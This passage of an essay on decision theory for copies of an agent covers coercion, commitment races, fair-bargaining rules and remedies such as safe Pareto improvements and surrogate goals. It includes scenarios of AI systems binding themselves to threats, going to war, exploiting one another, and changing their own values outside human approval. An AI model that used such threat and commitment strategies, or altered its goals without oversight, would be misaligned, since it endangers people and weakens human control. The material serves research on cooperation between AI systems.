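Before the toss, a policy of taking gives each copy an expected ½ × 7 + ½ × 2 = 4.5 units, and a policy of leaving the other copy alone gives 5. If value is proportional to units, both copies prefer to leave each other alone.

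Once a copy has seen that it is strong, it can compare 7 with 5 instead. If it updates on this, it takes the units. Its link to the other copy doesn't deter it, because the other copy woke up weak and has nobody to take from. So in this model, a strong copy refrains from taking the units only if it is updateless.

It also depends on linkage, which is easier to overlook. Suppose a copy chooses a policy from the prior but, like a causal agent, treats the other copy's policy as fixed. If it wakes weak, it gets some amount *k* that depends on what the other does. Taking when strong is then worth ½ × 7 + ½k, and refraining is worth ½ × 5 + ½k, so taking is better by 1 whatever *k* is. The copy accounts for the chance of being weak, but it doesn't think its policy has any bearing on how it would fare in that role. The average of 4.5 counts against coercion only for an agent that regards itself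 as choosing for both the robber and the victim.

### What the waste costs

The comparison generalises to any number of copies. Suppose there are *n* of them, each equally likely to have any role, with utility proportional to units. Let *T* be the total they hold if nobody coerces anybody, and *w* the amount that a policy of coercion destroys. If the copy in role *i* ends up with xᵢ units, each copy expects

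V = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)/n = (T − w)/n = T/n − w/n

So coercion lowers each copy's expected payoff, calculated from the prior, by w/n. The transfers cancel because whatever one role gains another loses, and the agent is equally likely to have either. With two copies and 1 unit destroyed, each copy expects 4.5 instead of 5, a loss of 0.5. The formula also covers the spending model, since when both copies spend units on power, they waste 4 in total and lose 2 each.

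The size of the theft doesn't affect the result. If the strong copy took all 5 of the weak copy's units and destroyed 1 of them, the holdings would be 9 and 0, and the average would still be 4.5.

A policy of seizing power applies to every copy that finds itself strong, so the losses from each seizure add up. Suppose 100 copies form 50 pairs, each with a strong and a weak member, and each seizure wastes 1 unit. The policy then wastes 50 units, and from the prior each copy has an expected loss of 0.5, the same as before. A single seizure among the 100 copies would give each an expected loss of only 0.01, but the policy's loss is tiny only if hardly any copies will ever be in a position to rob another.

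If utility is proportional to units, the argument against taking from the weak depends entirely on waste. If *w* is zero, the copies don't care whether the strong rob the weak. This is a serious gap, because a threat can take units without wasting any. As Schelling pointed out, a threat that succeeds never has to be carried out. Suppose the strong copy commits to a terrible punishment, and the weak copy hands over 3 units at once, with nothing broken. The holdings are now 8 and 2, but the average is still 5, so the argument doesn't count against the threat. In practice, threats usually do waste something, because the strong spend on weapons, the weak spend on locks, and some threats fail. But that waste depends on the circumstances, and the fact that the agents are copies doesn't guarantee it.

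If copies get diminishing returns from units, the argument doesn't need the premise about waste. Suppose a copy's utility is the square root of its units. An even chance of 8 or 2 is then worth only as much to it as a certain 4.5, so it prefers to keep its 5 even when the transfer wastes nothing. Waste makes the case stronger. If the transfer destroys 1 unit, an even chance of 7 or 2 is worth about as much as a certain 4.1.

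The objection disappears if each copy cares only about how far ahead of the other it is. Taking gives the strong copy a lead of 5 and the weak copy a deficit of 5, which average to zero, the same as if they leave each other alone. In the spending model, two copies that waste 4 units between them are also still level. Such an agent has no reason from the prior to avoid waste, however much is destroyed. So the premise that each party cares about its own share has to mean that it cares about the amount it gets, not only how far ahead it is.

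The argument also depends on the copies having equal chances of being strong. If a copy thinks it will be strong with probability *p*, it values taking at 7p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 5p, which is more than 5 when *p* is above 0.6. Only one copy can be strong, so they can't both be right to put their own chance that high. But if both are overconfident enough to do so, both will favour a policy of coercion that is bad for them on average.

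### Committing both to coerce and to resist

So far the weak copy has had no choice. Now suppose the strong copy makes a demand and commits to attacking if the weak copy refuses. If the weak copy yields, the strong copy gets 7 units and the weak copy gets 2, as before. If it refuses, the fight leaves the strong copy with 3 units and the weak copy with 1. A policy now has to specify what the agent does in each role.

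| Policy | Strong copy gets | Weak copy gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coerce when strong, yield when weak** | 7 | 2 | 4.5 |
| **Coerce when strong, resist when weak** | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **Refrain when strong, yield when weak** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Refrain when strong, resist when weak** | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Someone who considers the roles one at a time could easily choose the worst of these. Committing to coerce looks good in the strong role, because a weak copy that sees the commitment will yield and get 2 rather than fight and get 1. Committing to resist looks good in the weak role, because a strong copy that sees the commitment will hold back and get 5 rather than fight and get 3. Each commitment helps if the other side is still free to adapt to it. But when one procedure makes both commitments, neither side can adapt, and the copies fight.

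*The Commitment Races problem*, a forum post about agents that hurry to bind themselves before others do, explains why both commitments are tempting. It uses "consequentialist" narrowly, for an agent that chooses entirely by expected consequences and doesn't care whether past malice produced its options. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating, and will itself give in to credible threats unless it is worried enough about its reputation. According to the post, whoever commits first can therefore largely control those who commit later, sometimes even when the parties meet repeatedly.

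Which agent commits "first" in this sense depends on how much each has learned about the other when it chooses, and only loosely on clock time. Two copies that have thought for equally long can't get ahead of each other in this way, because by the time one has worked out what it will commit to, it has also worked out what the other will commit to. A copy that has had longer to think may have an advantage, but then the copies are no longer in the same situation.

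The post also describes agents that commit without knowing about each other's commitments and lock in an outcome that is terrible for both, as when both drivers in Chicken throw out their steering wheels. Resolving never to give in to bullies doesn't prevent this. In one of the post's examples, two AI systems separately modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying, and when they meet years later, they are locked into all-out war.

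Exact copies draw that line in the same place, so they won't fight over where it lies. They can still fight if their policy lets a strong copy do something that it requires a weak copy to punish. An agent that chooses a whole policy at once would notice that these commitments conflict and reject the combination, but an agent that settles each role separately might not.

Software may make these commitments easier to make. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an AI system that deploys subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. Such commitments could support the programs that cooperate only with programs like themselves. But the Center points out that they could also make conflict worse by letting several parties lock in incompatible demands.

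If exact copies refrain from making the demand when strong, it makes no difference whether they yield or resist when weak. It does matter if the strong copy sometimes makes the demand by mistake. If this happens with probability ε, a policy of yielding is worth 5 − 0.5ε and a policy of resisting is worth 5 − 3ε. The usual reason to resist is to deter demands, but a copy that already refrains doesn't need to be deterred. Yielding is therefore better between copies, because resistance only increases the loss from a mistaken demand.

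If a strong copy that updates could count on the weak copy to resist, it would hold back, since it would get 5 by holding back and only 3 by coercing. But copies share their procedure, so the weak copy updates too. Once it sees that the strong copy is bound to attack, it prefers 2 to 1 and yields. To make resistance credible, the agent has to stick to a policy of resisting even when doing so can no longer deter the attack, or bind itself in advance. So giving the weak copy a choice doesn't remove the need for updatelessness or real commitment.

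### When taking pays from the prior

The main exception is when copies gain more from each additional unit than from the last. If a copy's utility is the square of its units, taking gives the strong copy a utility of 7² = 49 and the weak copy 2² = 4, an average of 26.5. Leaving each other alone gives each copy 5² = 25. From the prior, both therefore prefer the policy of coercion, even though it leaves them with 9 units in total instead of 10.

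Taking is better than restraint only if the utility function is quite strongly curved and the waste is fairly small. If utility is the number of units raised to the power of 1.5, taking averages 10.7 and restraint averages 11.2, so restraint is still better. The two policies break even at a power of about 1.74. With squared utility, taking 3 units is better than restraint only if it destroys less than about 1.2 of them.

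In the spending model, squared utility doesn't change the outcome, because the spending on power is large compared with the inequality it creates. Copies get 25 each if neither spends on power and 9 each if both do. Even if they could use a shared coin to make sure only one of them spent, they would average (36 + 4)/2 = 20.

Even in the exception, copies that want unequal shares don't have to fight for them. The weak copy could hand over 3 units, leaving 8 and 2 and an average of (64 + 4)/2 = 34, or hand over everything, for an average of 50. Both are better than coercion, which destroys something the copies could have kept. And if units can change hands freely, it doesn't matter which copy is strong, so the rule could just as well give everything to the copy with the lower serial number.

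Squared utility therefore justifies inequality, but it justifies coercion only when no less wasteful method would produce that inequality. This could happen if the units were locked into the weak copy's machine, so that anyone removing them destroyed some. The policy must also make the weak role submit. If the strong copy coerced and the weak one resisted, their average utility would be (9 + 1)/2 = 5, a fifth of what they would get by leaving each other alone.

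An online exchange about idealised agents concerns the same exception. One participant suggested that such agents could escape commitment races by also keeping the commitments they would have made behind a veil of ignorance, where they didn't know who they were or what they valued. He thought they would not have wanted destructive races in that position. A critic replied that aggressive commitments may look good even there. Someone behind the veil could turn out to be powerful or weak, and if some powerful agents have strange enough utility functions, committing to aggression in case one is powerful is a good bet.

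The first participant asked why that would be a problem, since aggression seems to be the best outcome if the powerful gain more than the weak lose. The critic answered that some agents may gain almost without limit from aggression without being correspondingly rare, such as one whose utility grows exponentially with the number of paperclips. The critic valued happy people, at most in proportion to their number, and denied that turning all available resources into paperclips would be best by that standard.

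Coercion easily becomes attractive when utility is exponential. Suppose a copy's utility doubles with each extra unit, so that 5 units are worth 2⁵ = 32. Even if the strong copy destroyed 2 of the 3 units it took, the copies would hold 6 and 2 units, and their average utility would be (64 + 4)/2 = 34, which is more than 32.

The first participant seems to be right about copies of one agent. The copies share a utility function, so when they judge from the prior that coercion is better, no party behind the veil has different values that would lead it to disagree. The critic's objection is much stronger when the parties value different things, because the party with the most extreme utility function can then dominate the sum, and the others have no obvious reason to accept a calculation that allows this.

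The exchange also conflates aggression with waste. Behind a veil of ignorance, agents might well agree that the powerful should get nearly everything. They would have less reason to agree to a race that destroys part of what there is to share if those who turned out weak could be relied on to hand over their portion.

### Which decision theories hold back

The two models distinguish between agents that otherwise look alike. The table assumes that utility is proportional to units, that the copies choose whether to spend without seeing each other's moves, and that the weak copy can't resist.

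| Agent | Paying for power | Using power |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal, updates on its role** | spends; 3 each | takes; 4.5 on average |
| **Causal, binds itself after the copying but before the coin toss** | spends; 3 each | takes; 4.5 on average |
| **Causal, binds itself before the copying and cares equally about both successors** | refrains; 5 each | refrains; 5 each |
| **Evidential, updates on its role** | refrains; 5 each | takes; 4.5 on average |
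| **Logical, updates on its role** | refrains; 5 each | takes; 4.5 on average |
| **Logical and updateless** | refrains; 5 each | refrains; 5 each |

Evidential agents and logical agents that update behave alike here. If an evidential copy could bind itself between the copying and the toss, it would refrain from taking power in both models. The other copy would be in the same position, so one copy's commitment would be good evidence that the other had made the same one.

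The causal agent's behaviour depends on when it can bind itself. Before the copying, its commitment would cause both successors' actions, so it compares 5 units from refraining with 3 from spending in the spending model, and with 4.5 from taking in the taking model. It refrains in both models. After the copying, its commitment affects only its own conduct. It expects spending to gain it 1 unit, whatever the other copy does, and taking to gain it 2 if it turns out strong, so it commits to spend in the first model and to take if strong in the second.

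The early commitment works only if the original cares equally about its successors. Otherwise, it could use the same ability to commit that prevents conflict between the copies to make one serve the other. Suppose it regards the copy on the first machine as its real continuation and the other as a stranger. It could then bind the first copy to take when strong and the second never to take. The first copy would expect ½ × 7 + ½ × 5 = 6, and the second ½ × 5 + ½ × 2 = 3.5. The original could favor the first copy even more by binding the second to hand over everything it has.

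## Partial copies and commitment races

An agent can rarely be sure that the other party runs the same decision procedure. The other party may be a later version of the same program, an altered copy, or an unrelated agent that happens to resemble it. In the spending game, where each party can spend 2 units on power before the two divide 10, exact copies don't spend, but causal agents do. The advice therefore has to change from not spending to spending at some level of similarity between an exact copy and an entirely different agent.

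### How much likeness restraint needs

Suppose the agent thinks that with probability *q* the other's choice is linked to its own, so that both do the same thing. With probability 1 − q the other chooses independently, and then spends with some probability *r*. (The extension and its figures are a reconstruction.) As before, the parties get 5 each if both refrain and 3 each if both spend, while a lone spender gets 6 and leaves the other with 2. The agent therefore expects

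Refraining: 5q + (1 − q)[5(1 − r) + 2r] = 5q + (1 − q)(5 − 3r)

Spending: 3q + (1 − q)[6(1 − r) + 3r] = 3q + (1 − q)(6 − 3r)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 2*q* − (1 − *q*), or 3*q* − 1, so refraining is better exactly when *q* is above 1/3.

The probability *r* drops out because spending gains 1 unit against an independent party whatever that party does. The agent can therefore ignore how ruthless strangers are and weigh only a gain of 1 if the other party is independent against a loss of 2 if the other party is linked to it and spends too.

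For partial copies, unlike exact copies, the size of the advantage from power matters. If acquiring power takes *c* units and gives a lone owner *g* extra units, with *g* larger than *c*, restraint is better when *q* is above 1 − c/g. This threshold rises when power takes fewer units to acquire or brings a larger advantage. If 2 units were enough to secure all 10, so that *g* was 5, the agent would need a *q* above 3/5. If power brought its usual 3 units but took only half a unit to acquire, the agent would need a *q* above 5/6.

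Restraint is also harder to justify once an agent already has power. In the earlier example, a coin toss makes one copy strong, and taking from the weak copy raises the strong one from 5 units to 7 and lowers the weak one from 5 to 2. An updateless agent with a policy of taking gains 2 units if it turns out strong. If it turns out weak, it loses 3 units, but only if the other party's policy is linked to its own. Restraint is better when 3*q* is more than 2, or *q* is above 2/3, which is twice the threshold for buying power.

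In some games the agent does have to predict strangers. In Chicken with the earlier payoffs, two drivers get 2 each if both swerve and nothing if both go straight, while a driver who goes straight alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 1. If independent drivers never go straight, swerving is better only when *q* is above 3/5. If they go straight half the time, the threshold falls to 1/3. If they go straight more than three-quarters of the time, swerving is better even with no link.

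*q* is the probability that the other party refrains if the agent refrains, minus the probability that it refrains if the agent spends. Two parties can act alike nearly all the time without any link between their choices. For example, if nine strangers in ten buy power whatever the agent does, an agent that buys it will match them 90 per cent of the time, but *q* is zero.

An agent also has to account for what it already knows about itself. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, Anthony DiGiovanni considers someone whose trustworthiness affects both how he acts and the small facial expressions by which others judge him. If he already knows how trustworthy he is, acting badly gives him little further evidence about his expressions, and so about whether others will distrust him. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence. Similarly, two programs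 may both tend to hold back because the same people trained them to be cautious. A program that knows it is cautious learns less about the other from its own decision to hold back than the raw correlation suggests.

It is also not enough for both parties to favour the same decision theory. DiGiovanni distinguishes the theory an agent treats as its ideal from the whole procedure it uses to decide. Two agents that both accept logical decision theory can still model the bargain differently, notice different evidence about each other, and use different shortcuts where exact calculation would take too much computation. Any of these differences can lower *q*.

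Mistakes about *q* hurt one party more than the other. If one party puts it at 0.4 and the other at 0.2, the first refrains and gets 2, while the second spends and gets 6. Language models may run this risk. Chan (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings*, studied interactions in which agents influence each other without any causal contact. One reader thought the work showed a tendency towards superrationality, and that such reasoning seems to help some recent models at least avoid defecting against identical copies. But the reader warned that other models may exploit a model that simply expects them to reason as it does, and saw some evidence that GPT-5, the main example, was vulnerable to this.

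### The race to bind first

When agents are unsure how alike they are, they again have a reason to commit early, which Daniel Kokotajlo describes in *The Commitment Races problem*. Agents that weigh only consequences tend to give in to commitments they know about, so each wants the others to learn of its commitment before they make their own, and doesn't want to learn of theirs first.

Being early in this sense is different from being early by the clock. In an invented example, two parties must each write down a demand for part of 10 units. The first seals its demand in an envelope at noon. The second has the envelope on its desk at one o'clock but writes its own demand before opening it. The second party acted later, but the first party's demand had no effect on it. If it had opened the envelope first and found a demand for 9, it could only have chosen between 1 unit and nothing. It would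 have been in much the same position if it had left the envelope sealed but correctly worked out that the first party was bound to demand 9, so an agent can lose ground just by thinking accurately about its opponent.

Kokotajlo compares a commitment race to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing, which makes a pot of money grow, or taking most of the pot and ending the game. Both do well if they keep passing for a long time, but each would like to take the money just before the other does. Similarly, agents as a group do better if they learn about the world and each other before committing, but each has a motive to commit while it still knows little. A clever agent may therefore be bound by an obviously foolish commitment that it made before it became clever.

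An updateless agent does not let later information weaken its position. Kokotajlo points out that becoming updateless still does not avoid the commitment race, because it amounts to making a whole set of commitments at once, based on whatever the agent believes at that moment. No real agent has worked out everything that follows from its beliefs, so it has to decide how long to study game theory and the likely behaviour of other programs before it commits. If others can follow its reasoning in the meantime, it is under pressure to stop studying early. Kokotajlo says he resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and is now glad he had no way to bind himself.

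### Two respectable rules that clash

Kokotajlo describes two AI systems that end up at war because they define bullying differently. He suggests that one might regard any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other draws the line at the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. He gives no figures, so the ones below are a reconstruction to make the example more exact.

Two parties can share at most 10 units, and each party's value is proportional to the units it gets. The second party can use no more than 6, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Nash's rule gives each party 5, with or without the limit of 6. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule divides the units in proportion to the most each party could get, 10 and 6, so the first gets 6.25 and the second 3.75.

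If the first party insists on Kalai–Smorodinsky and the second on Nash, they demand 6.25 and 5 units. The demands total 11.25, so bargaining fails and both get nothing, although neither asked for more than its share under a well-known theory of fair bargaining. If each had insisted on the rule that favours the other, the demands would have totalled 8.75, leaving 1.25 units unclaimed.

Exact copies avoid this clash only if they choose one rule for both roles. Two copies could share the policy "As the first party, insist on Kalai–Smorodinsky; as the second, insist on Nash", and a copy might well adopt it if it looked for a fair rule only after learning its role. Evaluated from the prior, before the roles are known, this policy is worth nothing, whereas either rule is worth 5 on average if both parties apply it. An updateless copy will therefore reject the policy, but parties that are only partly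 alike lack this protection.

A party that isn't sure which rule the other follows can play safe. For the first party, this means asking for 5, which is compatible with either demand the second might make. It should insist on 6.25 only if it is more than 80 per cent sure (5/6.25) that the second will settle for 3.75. The second party should insist on 5 instead of 3.75 only if it is more than 75 per cent sure that the first will ask for no more than 5. If both parties are this confident, they will end up with nothing, although each made the choice that looked best to it.

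### Refusing some of the time

Yudkowsky replies that commitment races occur only among agents that reward whoever commits first, and that capable agents wouldn't do this. A responder in the ultimatum game can reject unfair offers with a probability that rises with their unfairness, instead of accepting every offer or rejecting every unfair one.

Suppose the proposer offers 4 units out of 10 and would keep 6, while the responder considers 5 fair. If the responder refuses with a probability just above 1/6, the proposer expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6, or 5. It would have done better to offer 5 in the first place, however early it committed itself. In general, the responder accepts an offer of *s* units, where *s* is less than 5, with a probability just under 5/(10 − s). The table gives the borderline cases. (The figures beyond the first row are a reconstruction.)

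| Offer | Proposer would keep | Chance of refusal must exceed | Responder expects about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1/6 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 7 | 2/7 | 2.14 |
| 2 | 8 | 3/8 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 9 | 4/9 | 0.56 |

Rejecting every unfair offer would also deter such offers, but graded refusal loses less when the parties honestly disagree about what is fair. If the first party in the previous example proposes the Kalai–Smorodinsky split of 6.25 and 3.75, a second party that believes in Nash's rule accepts it a little less than 80 per cent of the time. The first party then expects just under 5 and the second just under 3, whereas a flat refusal would leave both with nothing.

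Like resistance to coercion, graded refusal requires an agent that is updateless or has bound itself in advance. Any other responder will take an offer of 4 that the proposer can't change, because 4 is more than 3.33.

A commenter on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post of April 2025, argued that refusing a party that can no longer change its mind can still make sense, because the refusal is aimed at its earlier decision to become immovable. A party that has made itself as unresponsive as a rock once had a choice, and it chose partly by considering how others treat rocks. If most of the rocks that make demands began as greedy bargainers, others will learn to suspect rocks in general, and becoming one will no longer work as a disguise.

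DiGiovanni accepts that fair demands will probably be more common than aggressive ones, because a wider range of agents will agree to them. But he argues that graded refusal solves the whole problem only if virtually everyone adopts it or if the other party adapts its demand to one's own policy, and he sees no good reason to count on either. An agent that won't adjust its own policy to the other's because it fears exploitation can't be very confident that the other will adjust instead.

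The following calculation, which is a reconstruction, shows how much deterrence depends on the rest of the population. Suppose a fraction *f* of responders always accept an offer of 4, and the others refuse it just over one time in six. A proposer that can't tell them apart expects about 6f + 5(1 − f), or 5 + f, from making the unfair offer, so it does better than the 5 it would get from a fair split once more than a few responders always accept. The others could compensate by refusing more often. If half the population always accepts, the other half must refuse more than a third of the time. If more than five-sixths always accept, the proposer expects over 5 from the unfair offer even if everyone else always refuses, so the minority can't deter it.

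### Demands made without looking

The 2025 post offers a related scheme, supported by a worked example but no experiment. It is about artificial superintelligence (ASI) and disputes the idea that agents must commit in a hurry. According to the post, the main deadline is the moment when an agent reads the other's commitment, usually by simulating the other, and an agent can delay reading it until it has thought carefully about its own.

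Each party commits, without looking at the other's commitment, to a share of a pie and to a punishment if the two demands overlap. Suppose both commit to 51 per cent. Each then destroys whatever the other holds above 49 per cent, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Each punishment increases the other party's shortfall, which leads that party to punish more, but the shares settle at 47 per cent each. Together the parties lose 6 per cent of the pie because their demands overlapped by 2 per cent.

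The second punishment deters parties from inflating their demands. Without it, a party could demand 70 per cent in the hope of meeting someone who had asked for only 30. If it guessed wrong, it would still get the 49 per cent that it would have got by asking for less, so it would lose nothing by trying.

Under the full scheme, two parties that both demand *D* per cent each end up with 200 − 3*D* per cent (a reconstructed formula), so every extra point they both demand lowers each party's share by 3 points. If both demand 55 per cent, each gets 35, and if both demand 60, each gets 20. The scheme therefore works well only if the parties can guess each other's demands quite closely. The post assumes that superintelligent agents can. This is easy to believe of copies, but whether it is true of strangers is much of what is in dispute.

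The author became less confident within days. In a note of 13 April 2025, he put the chance that the idea works at 75 per cent, because an agent might accidentally imagine the other party accurately enough for a threat to reach it before it had committed. On 16 April he described a flaw that might be fatal. An agent could add an exception to its policy and yield to anyone who became immovable before they could have known about the exception. This seems to have no downside, since by definition the exception doesn't encourage anyone to become immovable. But if agents adopt it, those who bind themselves blindly will win, and the race begins again. The author now claims only that the scheme can stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

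DiGiovanni quotes another proposal for limiting the damage, from Yudkowsky. Each party lists outcomes, starting with the one it considers fair. Every later entry is worse for the party itself and slightly worse for the other, as in (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). The parties move down their lists until they reach an outcome both can accept. The other party gains nothing by holding out for more concessions, because its payoff also falls a little at each step.

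The procedure would save most of the 10 units when the two bargaining rules clash (again a reconstruction). Suppose that with each concession, the party making it loses ten times as much as the other. The lists that start at (6.25, 3.75) and (5, 5) then meet at about (4.9, 3.6), so each party gets slightly less than the other's rule would have given it. If the first party had started from a greedier (7, 3), it would have ended up with about 4.8 instead of 4.9.

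DiGiovanni accepts that the procedure works when both parties have agreed to use it, but doubts that both will agree. In his example, a friendly AI faces a second AI that has goals its makers did not intend and is confident that the friendly one will back down if a real fight threatens. If both adopt the procedure, the friendly AI will know that the worst kind of conflict is ruled out and may demand more, so the second AI opts out. The friendly AI could promise not to raise its demands, but the second AI would have to verify what the friendly AI would have demanded if the procedure had not been available. That is much harder than checking a promise about what it will do.

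### Updateless agents with different priors

Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that updateless agents fear information, since they can still learn and act on what they learn. He thinks learning of another party's commitment shouldn't harm them unless someone is specifically punishing them for knowing about it.

Martín Soto, who has argued that updatelessness leaves most such problems unsolved, accepts this account of learning but thinks it only moves the difficulty. An updateless agent must still decide from its prior whether to let its later acts depend on what it learns about the other party. Letting them depend on this can avoid a conflict, but the other party may predict that and exploit it. Soto argues that no rule settles which course is better for every prior, so agents with different priors may follow conflicting policies.

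Chicken shows how this can happen, using a reconstructed model. Suppose each driver either binds itself to go straight or stays flexible. A flexible driver swerves when it meets a bound one, and two flexible drivers toss a shared coin and expect 3 each. If a driver believes that the other is bound with probability *p* regardless of its own choice, it expects 5(1 − p) from binding itself and p + 3(1 − p) from staying flexible, so binding is better when *p* is below 2/3. Two drivers that both put *p* at 0.5 will bind themselves and crash, although each followed the policy that looked best from its prior. If one puts *p* at 0.5 and the other at 0.9, the first goes straight and the second swerves. They avoid a crash only by luck, because updatelessness does not make this combination of priors more likely.

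Exact copies that know they are copies escape this because their choices are linked. Each can see that either both will bind themselves or neither will, and that they get 3 each if neither does and nothing if both do. DiGiovanni reaches a similar conclusion in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. If two updateless agents both refuse to let their demands depend on each other's, they are back in a game of Chicken with simultaneous moves, and nothing guarantees that they start from the same prior.

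One participant in the debate proposed a version of graded refusal for this case. A driver who learns that the other has bound itself to go straight should also go straight with just enough probability to make the other wish it had agreed to toss a coin. With these payoffs, that probability has to be above 2/5, because the bound driver then expects less than 3 (a reconstructed figure). The drawback is that the drivers then crash more than two times in five. Soto objected that the other driver might have a different idea of fairness, and might be committed to punishing ideas of fairness too far from its own.

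Another participant suggested that agents should update on the results of their own calculations but not on what they observe. They would then never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and no race could begin until they had worked out where it would lead. Soto doubted that anyone can draw a sharp line between the two kinds of information. He also thought that an agent would want to give up the advantages of ignoring its calculations only if it expected others to do the same, which is another coordination problem.

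The most common reason for optimism is that far more intelligent agents will find a solution that people have missed. Soto replies that intelligence helps most with tasks whose difficulty stays fixed, such as beating a human at Go, whereas beating a copy of oneself does not get easier as one improves. Bargaining may be more like playing against a copy, because better reasoning helps the parties both to find agreements and to trick each other out of a larger share. He grants that the ability to find agreements might grow faster than the ability to trick, but regards that as a further assumption that needs its own defence.

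### The advantage of being unlike

So far *q* has been something the parties can only estimate, but an agent may be able to change it. DiGiovanni argues that a bargainer who expects others to comply with unconditional demands has an incentive to make its decisions depend as little as possible on theirs. If a party can make its reasoning unlike the other's, and is confident that the other will give in, it can demand more without implying that the other will also demand more.

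One commenter on updateless bargaining described a practical way for a driver in a game of Chicken to make itself hard to predict. The driver waits until just before the crash, then lets an obscure detail of its life history decide whether it swerves. The driver could easily look up this detail, but an opponent would have to simulate the driver's whole life to predict it.

In the spending game, an agent that breaks the link and spends while the other still holds back gets 6 instead of 5. But breaking the link is itself a choice, so if the agents are exact copies when one thinks of it, the other thinks of it too, and both break the link, spend, and get 3. If their decisions about whether to break the link are linked with probability *q*, and breaking it doesn't itself lower their payoffs, the threshold is the same 1/3 as before. (This is a reconstruction.) The argument against taking power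 therefore also counts against making oneself unlike one's copy in order to take it. It doesn't apply to agents whose reasoning had already diverged, or to an agent that somebody else has altered.

Agents may often diverge naturally in how they bargain. DiGiovanni points out that the best way to bargain depends on whom one bargains with. Two capable agents may use different methods because they learned from different opponents or started with different beliefs about whom they would meet. They may also face bargains with very high stakes well before they reason well enough for their methods to converge.

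One reader objected that causal agents could commit in advance to behave like logical agents whenever that benefited them, and so would have no special trouble bargaining. DiGiovanni answered that the trouble doesn't come from causal decision theory. Two agents that follow logical decision theory can still make incompatible demands if neither one's choice determines the other's.

### Proposed remedies

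Open-minded updatelessness is a proposal for handling commitments that an agent made before it had thought of everything relevant. The agent follows the policy its past self would have chosen if it had been aware of the possibilities it overlooked. It still ignores information that would merely weaken its bargaining position. An agent that committed to Nash's rule because it knew of no other could reconsider when it learned of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. DiGiovanni thinks this may well prevent such blunders, if agents can follow the procedure and convince others that they do. But the commitment race remains, because the agent still ignores what it learns about the other party's demand.

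A protocol called Boomerang would instead change how commitments take effect. Agents would publish their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain or one run by an international body. A commitment would bind only after a fixed waiting period. Before the period ended, the agent would have to decide whether to keep or withdraw the commitment, and submit that decision in a scrambled form that nobody could read until later. Of any two agents, only the one whose commitment took effect later could make its decision depend on the other's.

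In the proposal's example, a crash is worth −100 to each driver, going straight against someone who swerves is worth 10, and swerving is worth −20. Alice throws out her steering wheel one second into the race, and Bob throws out his a second later, before he sees that she has done so. Ordinarily they would crash. With a one-minute waiting period, each wheel comes back like a boomerang, and its owner has one last chance to catch it. Bob has submitted the instruction "If Alice keeps her commitment, withdraw mine", so she goes straight and he swerves. A further rule would let Bob offer a better deal, in which both stop and he calls her the braver driver and pays her one unit. That would leave her with 11 and him with −1.

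Under Boomerang, the first to commit still has an advantage, but the race is confined to the beginning and the loser can survive it. Bob could also refuse to withdraw, hoping to frighten Alice or earn a reputation for ruthlessness. The hardest part may be getting everyone to use the system. Agents must find it easier or more credible to commit there than elsewhere, because any agent that can bind itself immediately by other means escapes the waiting period. According to the proposal, agents would accept such rules more readily before they knew which of them would have the advantage, an argument that resembles the veil of ignorance.

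*Safe Pareto improvements* are meant to make conflict less harmful without changing the parties' demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published a research agenda on them in April 2026, describes them informally as changes to how agents bargain that make all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. In the agenda's example of how conflict could arise, two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out. A commitment to back down if the demands clash might not help, because the other party could exploit it by demanding more.

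One kind of safe Pareto improvement is a *surrogate goal*, something new that an agent starts to care about so that others will threaten that instead of what it originally valued. As an invented example, suppose the copy with 20 units starts to dislike the deletion of a worthless file as much as the loss of those units, and is just as likely to give in to a threat against either. If deleting the file takes the richer copy fewer resources than destroying the units, the richer copy will threaten the file. It can demand as much as before and expect the same response, but if it carries out the threat, the 20 units survive.

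Another kind is a *renegotiation program*. It bargains as the agent otherwise would, but if that leads to conflict and the other party has a similar program, it proposes a less destructive outcome and accepts it if the other party proposes the same one. In the agenda's example, two agents are negotiating over the values of a successor, and their demands of 50 and 80 per cent can't both be met. If both have renegotiation programs, they still try to seize control, but neither sets off the doomsday device that one of them would otherwise have used.

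The parties don't have to agree on what is fair, which is a considerable advantage over graded refusal and bargaining rules. The Center cites a 2024 paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues that gives conditions under which agents would each choose to use the same improvement, one that leaves none of them worse off than if it had conceded fully to the others' demands. In the clash between demands of 6.25 and 5, this would guarantee the first party 5 units and the second 3.75, where otherwise both would get nothing. Two parties that had each demanded 60 per cent would get at least 40. (These applications are a reconstruction.)

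But the same guarantee can encourage larger demands. If a failed demand leaves the first party no worse off than giving in, it may as well ask for 8 units instead of 6.25, which shrinks the second party's guarantee from 3.75 to 2. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It expects agents to take part only if they can be confident that doing so won't lead the other side to demand more, but it hasn't settled exactly what they would require. The agents may also prefer different improvements, in which case they face a new bargaining problem with lower stakes.

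The Center thinks that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without outside help, but that they or their developers might rule these out by mistake. For example, a developer might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda proposes testing current models for such mistakes, and reports that most current models reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements.

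According to the Center, surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. If an agent sets its demands while its original goals are exposed to threats, and later redirects those threats to something it never used to value, the other party may suspect that it set high demands because it expected to escape the harm of a fight.

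## How far the veil reaches beyond copies

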